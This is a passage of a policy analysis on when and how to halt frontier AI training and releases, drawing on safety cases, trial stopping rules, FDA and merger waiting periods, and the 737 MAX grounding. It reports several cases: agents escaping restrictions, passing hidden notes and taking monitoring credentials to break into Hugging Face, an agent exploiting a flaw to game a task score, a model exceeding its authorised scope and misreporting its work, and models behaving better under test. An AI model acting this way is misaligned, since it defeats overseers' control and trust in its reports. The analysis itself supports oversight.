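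A similar order for AI would have to define risky training just as carefully. Officials would also need another way to enforce it, because private investors and customers pay for frontier training, so no public agency can stop it by withholding a grant. Restricting the supply of chips is the closest substitute, but a company that already owns its data centres could continue training unless officials could also disable its chips.

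## What must be shown before a halt is ordered

An official would need grounds to stop a training run, even if they could do it as easily as the developer. The grounds can be a capability threshold set in advance, an incident, or the judgement of whoever holds the power. They differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof, meaning who loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

### Thresholds, incidents and judgement

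A capability threshold ties a halt to a specific ability, such as breaking into well-defended computers without human help. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to stock exchanges, which stop trading when prices move by a preset amount, so that nobody has to decide in a panic. An AI company can likewise write its rule before it has a launch date that a halt could delay.

OpenAI's pause in August 2026 partly followed such a rule. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company had preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra "may meet" its critical threshold for hacking. If a possible crossing is enough, an unclear test result stops the work until the developer finds better evidence, whereas the same result lets the work continue if someone must first show that the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI accepted the burden of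 providing evidence when it kept its largest run on hold until it had more evidence that the model behaved as its developers intended.

An incident can reveal a danger for which nobody had set a threshold. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave some employees a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI suspended access. It used the failures to write new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

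After an incident, the body ordering the halt need only show that the event happened and was serious enough. The developer then has to explain the cause. The drawback is that the harm may occur before the halt, as when American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX only after a second crash. An outside body also has to learn of the incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* argues that the EU's duty to report serious incidents may not cover the model that carried out most of that break-in, because OpenAI never put it on the market.

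OpenAI relied on judgement when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. She said the model exceeded its authorised scope and was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. In the quoted passage, she doesn't mention the model crossing any threshold.

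A company can act on such a judgement without persuading anyone outside the company. A public body would normally have to give reasons that could survive a challenge in court, so it would bear the burden of proof. But the public body can shift much of that burden to the company by withholding its findings. Perez notes that the US government did this in Anthropic's case.

### Safety cases and the burden of proof

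Requiring a safety case explicitly shifts the burden of proof to the developer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. If a training run or release needs an accepted safety case, an official can stop it without proving that it is dangerous. It cannot go ahead if the developer's argument fails or if the developer hasn't made one, so the requirement is a form of prior approval.

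According to Stelling and colleagues, a safety case for frontier AI usually rests on one of three claims: the model lacks the dangerous ability, safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. The company in the opening example would need the claim about safeguards, since its model plainly can help someone break into a network. The school-exercise trick defeats that claim, so the release would have to wait until the company repaired the safeguards or found a better argument.

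OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI models become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

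According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's guidelines require a colleague to write a dissent that looks for holes in the case for a training run, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new software flaw, OpenAI must begin a prepared plan to pause every affected run, so the case has to remain valid for as long as training lasts.

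The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release. The developer has to prove its case, but mostly to itself, because the reviewers who can veto training are still OpenAI's own managers. The board's safety committee can oversee their decisions.

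People can also write a safety case without properly checking whether the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people, although the fleet had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was already safe. To be useful, a safety case needs a reviewer who knows enough to find its weak points and is willing to reject it.

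On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers across the industry demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The proposal would combine a threshold with a safety case. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that it leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

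### How clinical trials limit false alarms

A body that requires stronger evidence before ordering a halt will order fewer needless halts but miss more real dangers. Medical researchers have studied this trade-off closely because they sometimes have to decide whether to end a trial while patients are still joining it. Many trials have a data monitoring committee, an independent group that examines the results as they accumulate. It can recommend stopping the trial if the treatment is harmful or clearly effective, or if the trial is unlikely to show a benefit.

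Each extra look at the data raises the risk that the committee will mistake chance for a real difference. Suppose a new drug is exactly as good as the old one. Researchers commonly treat a difference as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large no more than 5 per cent of the time, so a single test at the end carries a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. Five separate trials, each tested once, would have a 23 per cent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵). The risk is lower for five looks at the same trial, because each look includes all the earlier patients. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, a 1978 paper, puts it at about 14 per cent for five looks and 19 per cent for ten. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, gives 19 per cent for five looks, but that matches the 1978 paper's figure for ten.

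The O'Brien-Fleming method brings the overall risk back to 5 per cent by demanding much stronger evidence at the early looks. The evidence is measured by z, the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). A single test needs a z of 1.96 in either direction. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives the general formula, in which the critical value falls with the square root of the information collected. For five equally spaced looks it becomes:

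critical z at look k = 2.04 × √(5/k)

Statisticians choose the constant, 2.04, so that the total risk of a false alarm across all five looks is 5 per cent. At the first look, the critical value is 2.04 × √5, or 4.56.

| Look | Share of the data collected | Critical value of z | Equivalent significance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.8% |
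| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

Early results come from few patients and can vary widely, so only a very large difference justifies stopping at the first look. By the last look, the test is almost as easy to pass as an ordinary one. Pocock's method instead uses a significance level of about 1.6 per cent at all five looks, according to *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*. This makes it easier to stop early but makes the final test harder to pass.

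The choice of stopping rule can decide whether a trial continues. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalysed a trial of treatments for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. A Pocock-type rule would have ended the trial at the second interim analysis because a benefit seemed unlikely, whereas an O'Brien-Fleming rule would have let it continue.

Correcting for repeated looks at the data requires only a slightly larger maximum sample. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* applies the same method to software experiments, in which a company compares two versions of a product. With one interim look, the correction raised the maximum sample from 500 to at most 519.

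### A trial stopped early, and who made the decision

In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had been shown to suppress. In April 1989, its monitoring board recommended ending treatment with two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, and the government institute that sponsored the trial agreed. According to the investigators' 1991 report in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5 per cent).

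The drugs had affected the heartbeat as doctors wanted, but more patients had died. Doctors learned that they could not judge a treatment by a convenient measurement they only expected to track survival. The board also kept its recommendation narrow, so a third drug stayed in the trial until 1991, when researchers stopped testing it early too.

A committee of this kind usually advises whoever makes the final decision. In *Protocol for a randomised controlled trial of treatment of asymptomatic candidiasis*, for example, the committee advises on whether to continue, and the trial's steering group decides. The sponsor, which is responsible for the trial, answers to regulators and patients for what happens after a stop. Separating these roles also lets the committee study the results while the people treating patients remain unaware of them, since knowing the results could influence the treatment.

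The arrangement works in drug trials partly because a sponsor that ignored a warning that its drug was killing people would struggle to justify itself to regulators and ethics committees. An American AI company that ignored a recommendation to hold a model would face less outside pressure, because no regulator has to approve the release. A purely advisory committee is therefore likely to be weaker in an AI company than in a drug trial. Whoever sets one up could still borrow a rule from tr
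ial protocols. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing them, requires a statement beforehand of who will see the interim results and who will make the final decision to stop.

### The limits of AI evaluations as grounds for a halt

The heart trial had about 1,500 patients, a comparison group and an outcome, death, that everyone counts the same way. AI evaluators seldom have evidence this good. They can run a model through a task a thousand times, but this is like examining one patient a thousand times. The runs show how often the model fails that task, but may reveal little about what it will do with different tools or a determined user.

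Developers also run many tests throughout training. If a company ran 20 independent tests, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64 per cent. It could tighten its thresholds, as the O'Brien-Fleming method does, but a model changes between checkpoints, so an alarming early result may be correct even if a later one looks better. Requiring overwhelming evidence early in training is also a poor rule where a missed danger could be catastrophic. A weak early warning might instead justify a pause of a few days to repeat the test, with stronger evidence needed for a longer one.

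Companies don't agree on what to measure or what level is too high. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies they examined scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Several companies judged their risks relative to those of competitors, which could lower standards across the industry.

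In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* reports that he did not specify the first limit. According to InfoCom, he acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code. Like the heartbeat readings in the 1989 trial, perplexity is easier to measure than the danger but may not track it.

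Task scores can mislead as well. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to recreate a program but instead exploited a flaw to read the original, copied the answer and was rewarded for completing the task. Anyone who saw only the score would have credited the agent with skill at recreating programs rather than at exploiting flaws.

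An AI model may behave better when it recognises a test, a problem that doesn't arise when a trial counts deaths among heart patients. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI wants developers to track this behaviour and set limits that block further progress. Statistical boundaries don't solve the problem because they protect only against random error. If a model behaves well only during tests, running more of them makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. An official relying on such tests would tend to order too few halts.

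The developer usually controls what outsiders can examine, even when it allows embedded evaluators. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face but limited the period they could study. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, while Redwood says the period began on 26 June. Either way, the period excluded the first signs of trouble in May.

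### From the first signs in May 2026 to recognition in July

OpenAI had evidence that its agents were escaping their restrictions long before it understood that they had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that in May, agents facing tasks that should have been impossible began leaving notes for one another in a shared file store. In late May, an internal team saw agents reach the open internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to the agents' message board but let the test continue.

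The agents entered Hugging Face's servers on 9 July. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack a week later, OpenAI asked it whether OpenAI had been affected, according to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some passwords and keys that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that its own agents had carried out the attack.

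By then, nearly eight weeks had passed since the internal team saw agents on the internet, and 23 days since the alert. Throughout that time, OpenAI had the authority to stop its own test. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. If someone had connected the signs in May, OpenAI could have suspended the tests about six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. Even a suspension on 27 June would have come 12 days before the agents got there.

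OpenAI notes in its report that the signs are easier to read in hindsight. A company that runs thousands of agents must see a lot of odd network traffic, and it would get little done if it stopped a test every time. OpenAI has since adopted its 30-minute limit for dismissing serious alerts, and its September guidelines add an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

The 30-minute rule might well have stopped the test on 27 June if someone had classed the alert as a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The automatic pause would not have helped, because staff did respond to the alert. Neither rule would have helped much in May if the team that saw the agents on the internet did not treat this as an emergency.

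An outside body that relied on OpenAI's reports would probably have learned nothing in May, since employees seldom report what they don't think is important. It would have needed access to the original records, people able to interpret them, and assurance that the records were intact. Axios reports that the agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which might have let a more capable system tamper with the evidence. OpenAI now recommends that developers store records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them.

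## How long a halt should last and what happens when the time runs out

OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to understand what its agents were doing in the spring of 2026, so a two-week halt ordered in May might have expired before anyone knew what to look for. A longer halt would have given investigators more time, but each extra day would also have burdened the company and its customers. Economists studied this kind of trade-off in the 1970s, when they asked whether governments should allow building on wild land.

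### The value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered land that nobody can restore after developing it. They argued that planners should develop such land more slowly if its future value is uncertain, because they can still build later if they wait.

Suppose a planner could flood a valley to make a reservoir. The reservoir brings a net gain of 10 if the valley is ordinary and a net loss of 8 if it contains something precious, and the two are equally likely. Building now gives an average gain of 1, which is better than never building. But suppose a year's study would settle the question at a cost of 2. A planner who waits for the study builds only if the valley is ordinary, for an average gain of 3 after the cost of the study.

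The economist Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. He showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages choose the irreversible option too often. This planner would make that mistake by building at once for a gain of 1.

The argument for waiting holds only if the step is hard to undo and something useful is learned during the wait. Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, while a release through the company's own servers can be undone only partly. Whether anything useful is learned depends on what testers do with the time. Delay can also cause irreversible losses, such as the death of a patient waiting for a treatment that the model would have helped to find.

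### A calculation of the best length

A simple calculation shows how these considerations determine the length of a halt. It uses four quantities:

- p, the chance that the AI model has a serious hidden fault;
- L, the loss that the fault would cause and that a halt could avoid;
- k, the daily rate at which checking finds a fault that is there;
- c, the cost of each day's delay.

If testers find faults at a steady rate, the chance that they have found an existing fault after T days is 1 − e^(−kT). The average net gain from a halt of T days is therefore:

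net gain = pL(1 − e^(−kT)) − cT

The halt should continue until another day of checking is worth only what it costs. That gives the best length:

T = (1/k) ln(pkL/c)

If pkL is no more than c, even the first day isn't worth its cost, and the best delay is zero.

Suppose the chance of a fault is 2 per cent, the avoidable loss is $50 billion, checking finds faults at a rate of 5 per cent a day and each day's delay costs $10 million. These numbers are invented to show how the formula works. The first day of checking is worth about $50 million, five times its cost. The best delay is about 32 days, by which time testers have an 80 per cent chance of finding a fault if there is one. On average the halt avoids $800 million of losses and costs $322 million, for a net gain of about $478 million. In 98 cases out of 100 there is no fault, so the halt costs $322 million and avoids no loss.

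The result depends heavily on how good the checking is. With the other numbers unchanged, halts of different lengths would have these average net gains:

| Length of halt | Good checking (k = 0.05) | Slower checking (k = 0.02) | Poor checking (k = 0.005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $363 million | $104 million | −$72 million |
| 30 days | $477 million | $151 million | −$161 million |
| 60 days | $350 million | $99 million | −$341 million |
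| 90 days | $89 million | −$65 million | −$538 million |

When checking is poor, the best delay is zero, because the first day is worth only $5 million, less than it costs. Past a certain point, giving weak testers more days costs more than the few additional faults they find are worth, so better tests would do more good than a longer halt. With these values for p, L and c, the best delay is never longer than about 37 days, whatever the rate of checking.

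The best delay also falls to zero if a rival is about to release a similar model that would cause 80 per cent of the loss anyway. The avoidable loss is then only $10 billion, and the first day of checking is worth exactly the $10 million it costs. Anthropic made a similar argument in June, when it said other public models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. A halt that covers every company with a comparable model avoids this problem, which is a good reason to prefer a general rule to an order against one company.

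Someone who fears a much larger catastrophe will want a longer halt, but not proportionally longer. If the avoidable loss were a hundred times larger, at $5 trillion, the best delay with good checking would be only roughly four times as long, at about 124 days. By then testers would have found almost everything they would ever find.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that engineers can repair a fault as soon as testers find it, but repairs take time and testers then have to check them. It also assumes a steady rate of discovery, although testers usually find the easy faults first. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, ordinary checking may never find the fault, however long the halt lasts. The formula also leaves out false alarms, which would add to the cost.

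Testers may also learn less during a complete hold than during a limited release. OpenAI's earlier tests of its model for long tasks missed some failures, which the company discovered only after employees had started using the model. Testers might find faults in such a model faster if a hold let a small group use it under supervision, though this would expose the group to some risk.

The calculation adds up losses and benefits regardless of who gets them. A company bears much of the loss from a delay, while strangers may bear most of the harm from a fault. The company will therefore tend to want a shorter halt than the formula gives, and an official who gets blamed for disasters but not for lost benefits will tend to want a longer one. Companies may also change how they test once they know that someone will check. Some would test more thoroughly before submitting a model, and others might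 leave the testing to the officials.

Nobody can estimate p or L for a new frontier model with much confidence, so an authority could not use the formula to choose between 30 days and 35, but could use it to see what would have to be true to justify a particular period. For 90 days to be the best length, the expected loss (p times L) would have to be about two and a half times larger than in the example, even with the most favourable rate of checking.

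### The 30 days before a drug trial

The United States has long used two fixed waiting periods, one for drug trials and one for mergers. Anyone who wants to test a new drug on people in the country must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, the trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, or earlier if the FDA agrees. Under *SOPP 8201*, the FDA's staff procedure for vaccines and other biological products, reviewers are to examine every new application within that time.

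If the reviewers find a problem, the FDA can impose a clinical hold. The order can delay a trial that hasn't begun or suspend one under way. During a suspension, researchers can't give the drug to new patients, and existing patients should stop taking it unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. An order to withdraw an AI model could make a similar exception for users who would be in danger without it, though the June order against Anthropic made none at first.

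For phase 1, when researchers first try a drug on people, the FDA can impose a hold if:

- the trial exposes people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury;
- the doctors running it are not qualified;
- the document that briefs them is misleading or leaves out something important;
- the application contains too little information to assess the risks;
- the drug treats a life-threatening disease and the trial wrongly excludes patients because it might harm their fertility or future children.

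In later, larger trials, the FDA can also object to a design that clearly won't answer the trial's question. Because too little information is a ground for a halt, the FDA doesn't have to show that the drug is dangerous, and much of the burden of proof falls on the company.

Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, the FDA must try to settle the matter with the company before it orders a hold. According to FDA guidance from 2000, most potential holds end at this stage. If discussion fails, the official in charge of the review can order the hold by telephone, with a brief reason, and must send a full written explanation within 30 days. A 30-day deadline would be too long for AI. Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, so under the same rule the company could have got its model back before it received the full explanation.

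To restart the trial, the company must correct the problem or otherwise satisfy the FDA. Once the company sends a complete response, the FDA has 30 days to lift the hold or explain why it won't. If the FDA misses that deadline, the trial stays stopped. Congress created the duty to respond within 30 days in a 1997 law, and the FDA added it to its regulations the following year, according to the Federal Register (1998).

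So what happens when the time runs out depends on whether the FDA has already objected. An overworked reviewer who does nothing lets a new trial begin but keeps a trial on hold from resuming. This seems sensible, because by the time of a hold the FDA has identified a specific problem, and the company should have to resolve it.

A hold can also come close to a refusal if nobody acts. If every trial under an application has been on hold for a year, the FDA may declare the application inactive, and it may terminate the application after five more years. To revive an inactive application, a company must submit a new plan, which starts another 30-day review period. The trial can begin after that if the FDA doesn't object.

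### The merger waiting period

Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, which enforce competition law. Under *15 USC 18a*, they may not complete the deal until both sides have filed and the waiting period has expired. The period is normally 30 days, or 15 for a cash offer to buy shares from the public.

Before the first waiting period ends, the agency handling the case can make a second request, which asks the companies for more documents and data. The eCFR requires a complete response to every item. A second waiting period starts only when the companies have complied, and it normally lasts 30 days. It lasted 20 days until February 2001, when an amendment by Congress took effect. An explanation from about 2000, published by the Nippon Foundation, gives the earlier figure.

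The agency can make a second request without accusing the companies of anything, but the request gives it less power than a hold gives the FDA. The companies can complete the merger once the second period ends, and to stop them the agency must ask a federal court for an injunction. Expiry doesn't count as approval, though, and the agency can still sue after the merger.

| | Drug trial | Merger |
|---|---|---|
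| First waiting period | 30 days after the FDA receives the application | 30 days after both sides file |
| If the agency does nothing | The trial may begin | The merger may go ahead |
| How the agency gets more time | It imposes a hold on one of the listed grounds | It requests more information |
| Second period | 30 days for the FDA to answer a complete response | 30 days after the companies comply |
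| If the agency does nothing then | The trial stays stopped | The merger may go ahead |
| How the agency stops it for good | It terminates the application | It asks a court to block the merger |

If the regulator does not act by the end of either waiting period, the companies can merge. But the second period starts only once they have submitted their documents, so they partly control how long the process takes. If they spend four months collecting documents, a nominal 60 days of waiting becomes about six months, which gives them a reason to cooperate quickly. An AI authority could likewise start a waiting period only after a company had handed over its test results and given evaluators full access.

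What each agency protects helps explain why the final defaults differ. An injury to a patient in a trial may be permanent, while the company can usually run the trial later. A merger is also hard to reverse, but a long delay may destroy the deal, and the law leaves it to a judge to decide whether to block it.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

A deadline also affects how officials decide. Until 1992 the FDA faced no time limit on deciding whether a company could sell a new drug. Drug companies and patients complained that it was too slow, and Congress let it charge companies fees in exchange for faster decisions. The FDA promised to decide 90 per cent of applications for the most important new drugs within six months, and 90 per cent of the rest within 12 months. After 1997 it cut the 12-month limit to ten. If it missed these targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars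 that paid for its staff.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard University, studied whether the deadlines made decisions worse. In a paper published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008, he and his co-authors Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs approved shortly before their deadlines with drugs approved at other times. About 14 per cent of the drugs approved near a deadline were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a black-box warning, the strongest warning on an American drug label, compared with 3 per cent of the others.

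The FDA found errors in the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's own records had also missed many. His published correction gave 15 per cent for 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 per cent for 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. On these rounded figures, the ratio between the two groups' odds (the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) falls from about 5.3 to 3.4. The corrected percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few mistakes could change the result a lot.

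Carpenter returned to the question with a larger data set in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), which first examined when the FDA approved 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008. For the most important drugs, the monthly approval rate in the sixth month, just before the deadline, was about eight times the rate in the fourth month and nearly twelve times the rate in the eighth. There was no such peak before Congress introduced the deadlines, and when the deadline for ordinary drugs moved from 12 months to ten, the peak moved too. This is strong evidence that the deadlines changed when the FDA made decisions.

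They then examined the later safety record of 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease each drug treated, how new the drug was and how experienced its maker was. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. They were also more likely to have some dosage forms discontinued, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

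The obvious objection is that reviewers take longest over doubtful drugs, so these drugs would be decided near the deadline and cause more trouble later even if nobody had rushed. To address this, Carpenter and his colleagues also compared drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs that had reached the same point in their review before deadlines existed, and they report similar results. They suspect that reviewers cut short the final steps of settling the label's warnings and planning how to manage a drug's risks.

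Clark Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had answered the first study, joined Schick and Lanthier in replying to the second. Their paper, *Time Enough for Safety*, says the 2012 study contains clear errors and omits obvious explanations. In their corrected data, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. The FDA had an interest in this conclusion, but its economists also knew the agency's records well.

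Later evidence suggests that officials can rush even when they have no legal deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved at these times are associated with more hospitalisations and deaths. A summary published by the Cato Institute under the same title proposes that agencies spread their approvals more evenly, or hold some drugs from busy periods for a second review before final approval.

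The effect of the FDA's deadlines on the timing of approvals is well established, but whether they made approved drugs less safe is disputed. Even if they did, it doesn't follow that the FDA should have had no deadlines, since patients benefited from getting good drugs sooner. Carpenter and his colleagues accept that this benefit could outweigh the harm. The more useful lesson is that deadlines give officials a reason to rush, because a missed deadline is obvious and quickly penalized, whereas the harm from a careless approval may take years to appear and may never be traced to the official responsible.

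### Review periods of 30 and 90 days for AI

Most of the periods suggested for AI, including those in Executive Order 14409 and Amodei's proposal, are between 30 and 90 days. In the calculation above, with good checking, the first 30 days of a halt avoid $777 million of losses on average. The next 60 days avoid only another $212 million and cost $600 million. If every model were halted for 90 days, most of the halted time would therefore go to models in which testers had already found nothing.

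The case for a longer halt is much stronger after a warning. Suppose on the thirtieth day testers see something they can't explain and now put the chance of a serious fault at 20 per cent. If the other numbers stay the same, the best further delay is about 78 days. This favours the structure of the merger rules, which set a short period for everyone and allow an extension only if the authority can name the question it still needs to answer. In the opening example, the authority could extend the period to test the repair to the safeguards, but not simply because its staff were busy.

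Unlike the executive order, a good rule would specify when the review period starts, for example when the company has submitted a complete file and given testers access to the version it plans to release. But companies often change a model until shortly before launch, and restarting the full 30 days after every change would discourage them from fixing faults they found late. A check of a few days might be enough if the company had only strengthened a safeguard, while further training of the model would justify a new period.

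The default when a halt expires should depend on how easily the company can undo the halted step. If the model will run on the company's own servers, the release can go ahead when the first period ends, because an authority with a power to suspend could still act later. If the company plans to publish the weights, the safer default is to keep the halt in place until the authority decides, because no later order could undo publication. Internal use for AI research is harder to classify, because the company can only partly undo it. The FDA's arrangement might suit this case. The company could start using the model after the waiting period unless the authority had raised a specific objection, in which case it would have to wait until the objection was resolved.

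If a halt continues by default when the time runs out, an authority could block a company for months without giving a reason that a court could examine. The authority would at least need a duty to answer within a fixed time, as the FDA has. It would also need enough staff to do so, because an understaffed office would either let models through unexamined or hold them for no good reason, depending on the default.

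The drug studies also suggest that an AI testing body should not lose funding for missing a target, because that penalty rewards hasty approvals, and that it should expect to receive several models at once. If a 30-day review had preceded Fable 5's release on 9 June and GPT-5.6's limited release on 26 June, the two reviews would have overlapped for about two weeks. Testers who ran out of time could record the open questions and return to them after the release. This resembles the holding tank but doesn't keep the product off the market, so it would be reasonable only for a model on the company's own servers.

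### Publishing the time to build and the time to check

Nobody outside the companies knows how long it takes to check a frontier model properly, so any fixed period for a halt is something of a guess. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing two figures for every new generation of models. The time to build would run from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check would be how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review, with its contents agreed by the parties beforehand. The review would cover what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with and what remains unexplained.

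The proposal measures whether a model has been checked rather than whether it is understood, because a review with fixed contents can be finished, while nobody may ever fully understand a model. The check also doesn't have to take less time than the training. A company that spends six months building a model and eight checking it does nothing wrong, provided it waits for the results before taking the next risky step.

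The concern is "review debt", the proposal's term for the unanswered questions that a company carries from one model to the next. Suppose, for illustration, that checking a model takes a company 60 days and that building its next three models takes 180, 90 and 45 days respectively. If the company starts each model as soon as it finishes the last, it will complete the third before it has finished checking the second. A fault found on day 50 of that check may already be present in the third model. To prevent this, Rosenbacke and colleagues want each company to publish in advance a rule that lists what it must finish before the next major step. The rule might require it to complete certain tests, review serious incidents and either resolve the remaining doubts or accept them openly.

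A company could manipulate both figures. It could start the building clock late by describing early training as research, or define the review so narrowly that it leaves out the difficult questions. Under the proposal, an independent supervisor would therefore keep both clocks, audit a sample of decisions and publish any change to the counting rules. The building clock would have separate stages to make a late start easier to notice. Until such a supervisor exists, the company would keep the clocks and disclose that it does.

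Even honestly reported figures would not show whether a model is safe. A short check may be excellent or careless, and the drug studies suggest that pressure to finish can make people careless. The company therefore could not set a deadline for the review team. But if the company must wait for the team before taking its next step, and the team has no deadline, the arrangement becomes prior approval with no time limit. The proposal partly avoids this because a company would at first only publish the figures and its rule. It would bind itself to stop only under a later contract that also covered its competitors. That contract would need a date by which the team must either finish or explain what is still missing.

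The figures would be more useful for setting a waiting period if they also showed when in each review the team found its most serious faults. If most appeared in the first three weeks, 30 days would probably be enough, but officials would have a reason to ask for 90 if serious faults were still appearing in the third month. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want companies to record the time between the first sign of a problem and its recognition, which would help for the same reason. The single incident at OpenAI is too little evidence for an industry-wide rule.

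## How a halt ends: repair, appeal and override

Once investigators have found a fault, a halt normally lasts until someone has repaired it and convinced the authority that the repair works. A court or a more senior official may end the halt sooner. The best-documented recent example of a long halt that ended in repair is the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, which lasted 20 months.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

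On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had wrongly indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high. Flight software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, let it keep flying. On 7 November it ordered pilots to follow a revised emergency procedure while Boeing worked on the software. Weeks later, FAA staff estimated that without a repair the fleet would have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The repair was due by July 2019, so officials presumably thought the risk until then was small. On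 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after MCAS reacted to another false reading, killing 157 people.

China grounded the 737 MAX the next day. *EASA Suspends 737 MAX Operations* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2019) reports that Britain, Australia, France, Germany and several other countries had followed by 12 March, when the European Union's aviation agency suspended all 737 MAX flights in Europe as a precaution. That evening, the FAA's acting head said that the agency's review of the data provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". Canada acted on 13 March because of satellite data that Fortune (2019) described as new but inconclusive. The FAA grounded the aircraft at 3 p.m. that day.

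The FAA's evidence had improved overnight, and much of it came from Boeing. On the morning of 13 March, Boeing showed Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, the overlaid flight paths of the two aircraft. It also told him that a part found in the wreckage showed the wing flaps had been retracted, as they must be for MCAS to activate. The FAA did not yet have data from the Ethiopian aircraft's flight recorder. Bahrami told the House committee's staff that he then went to the acting head's office and said, "we need to ground the fleet."

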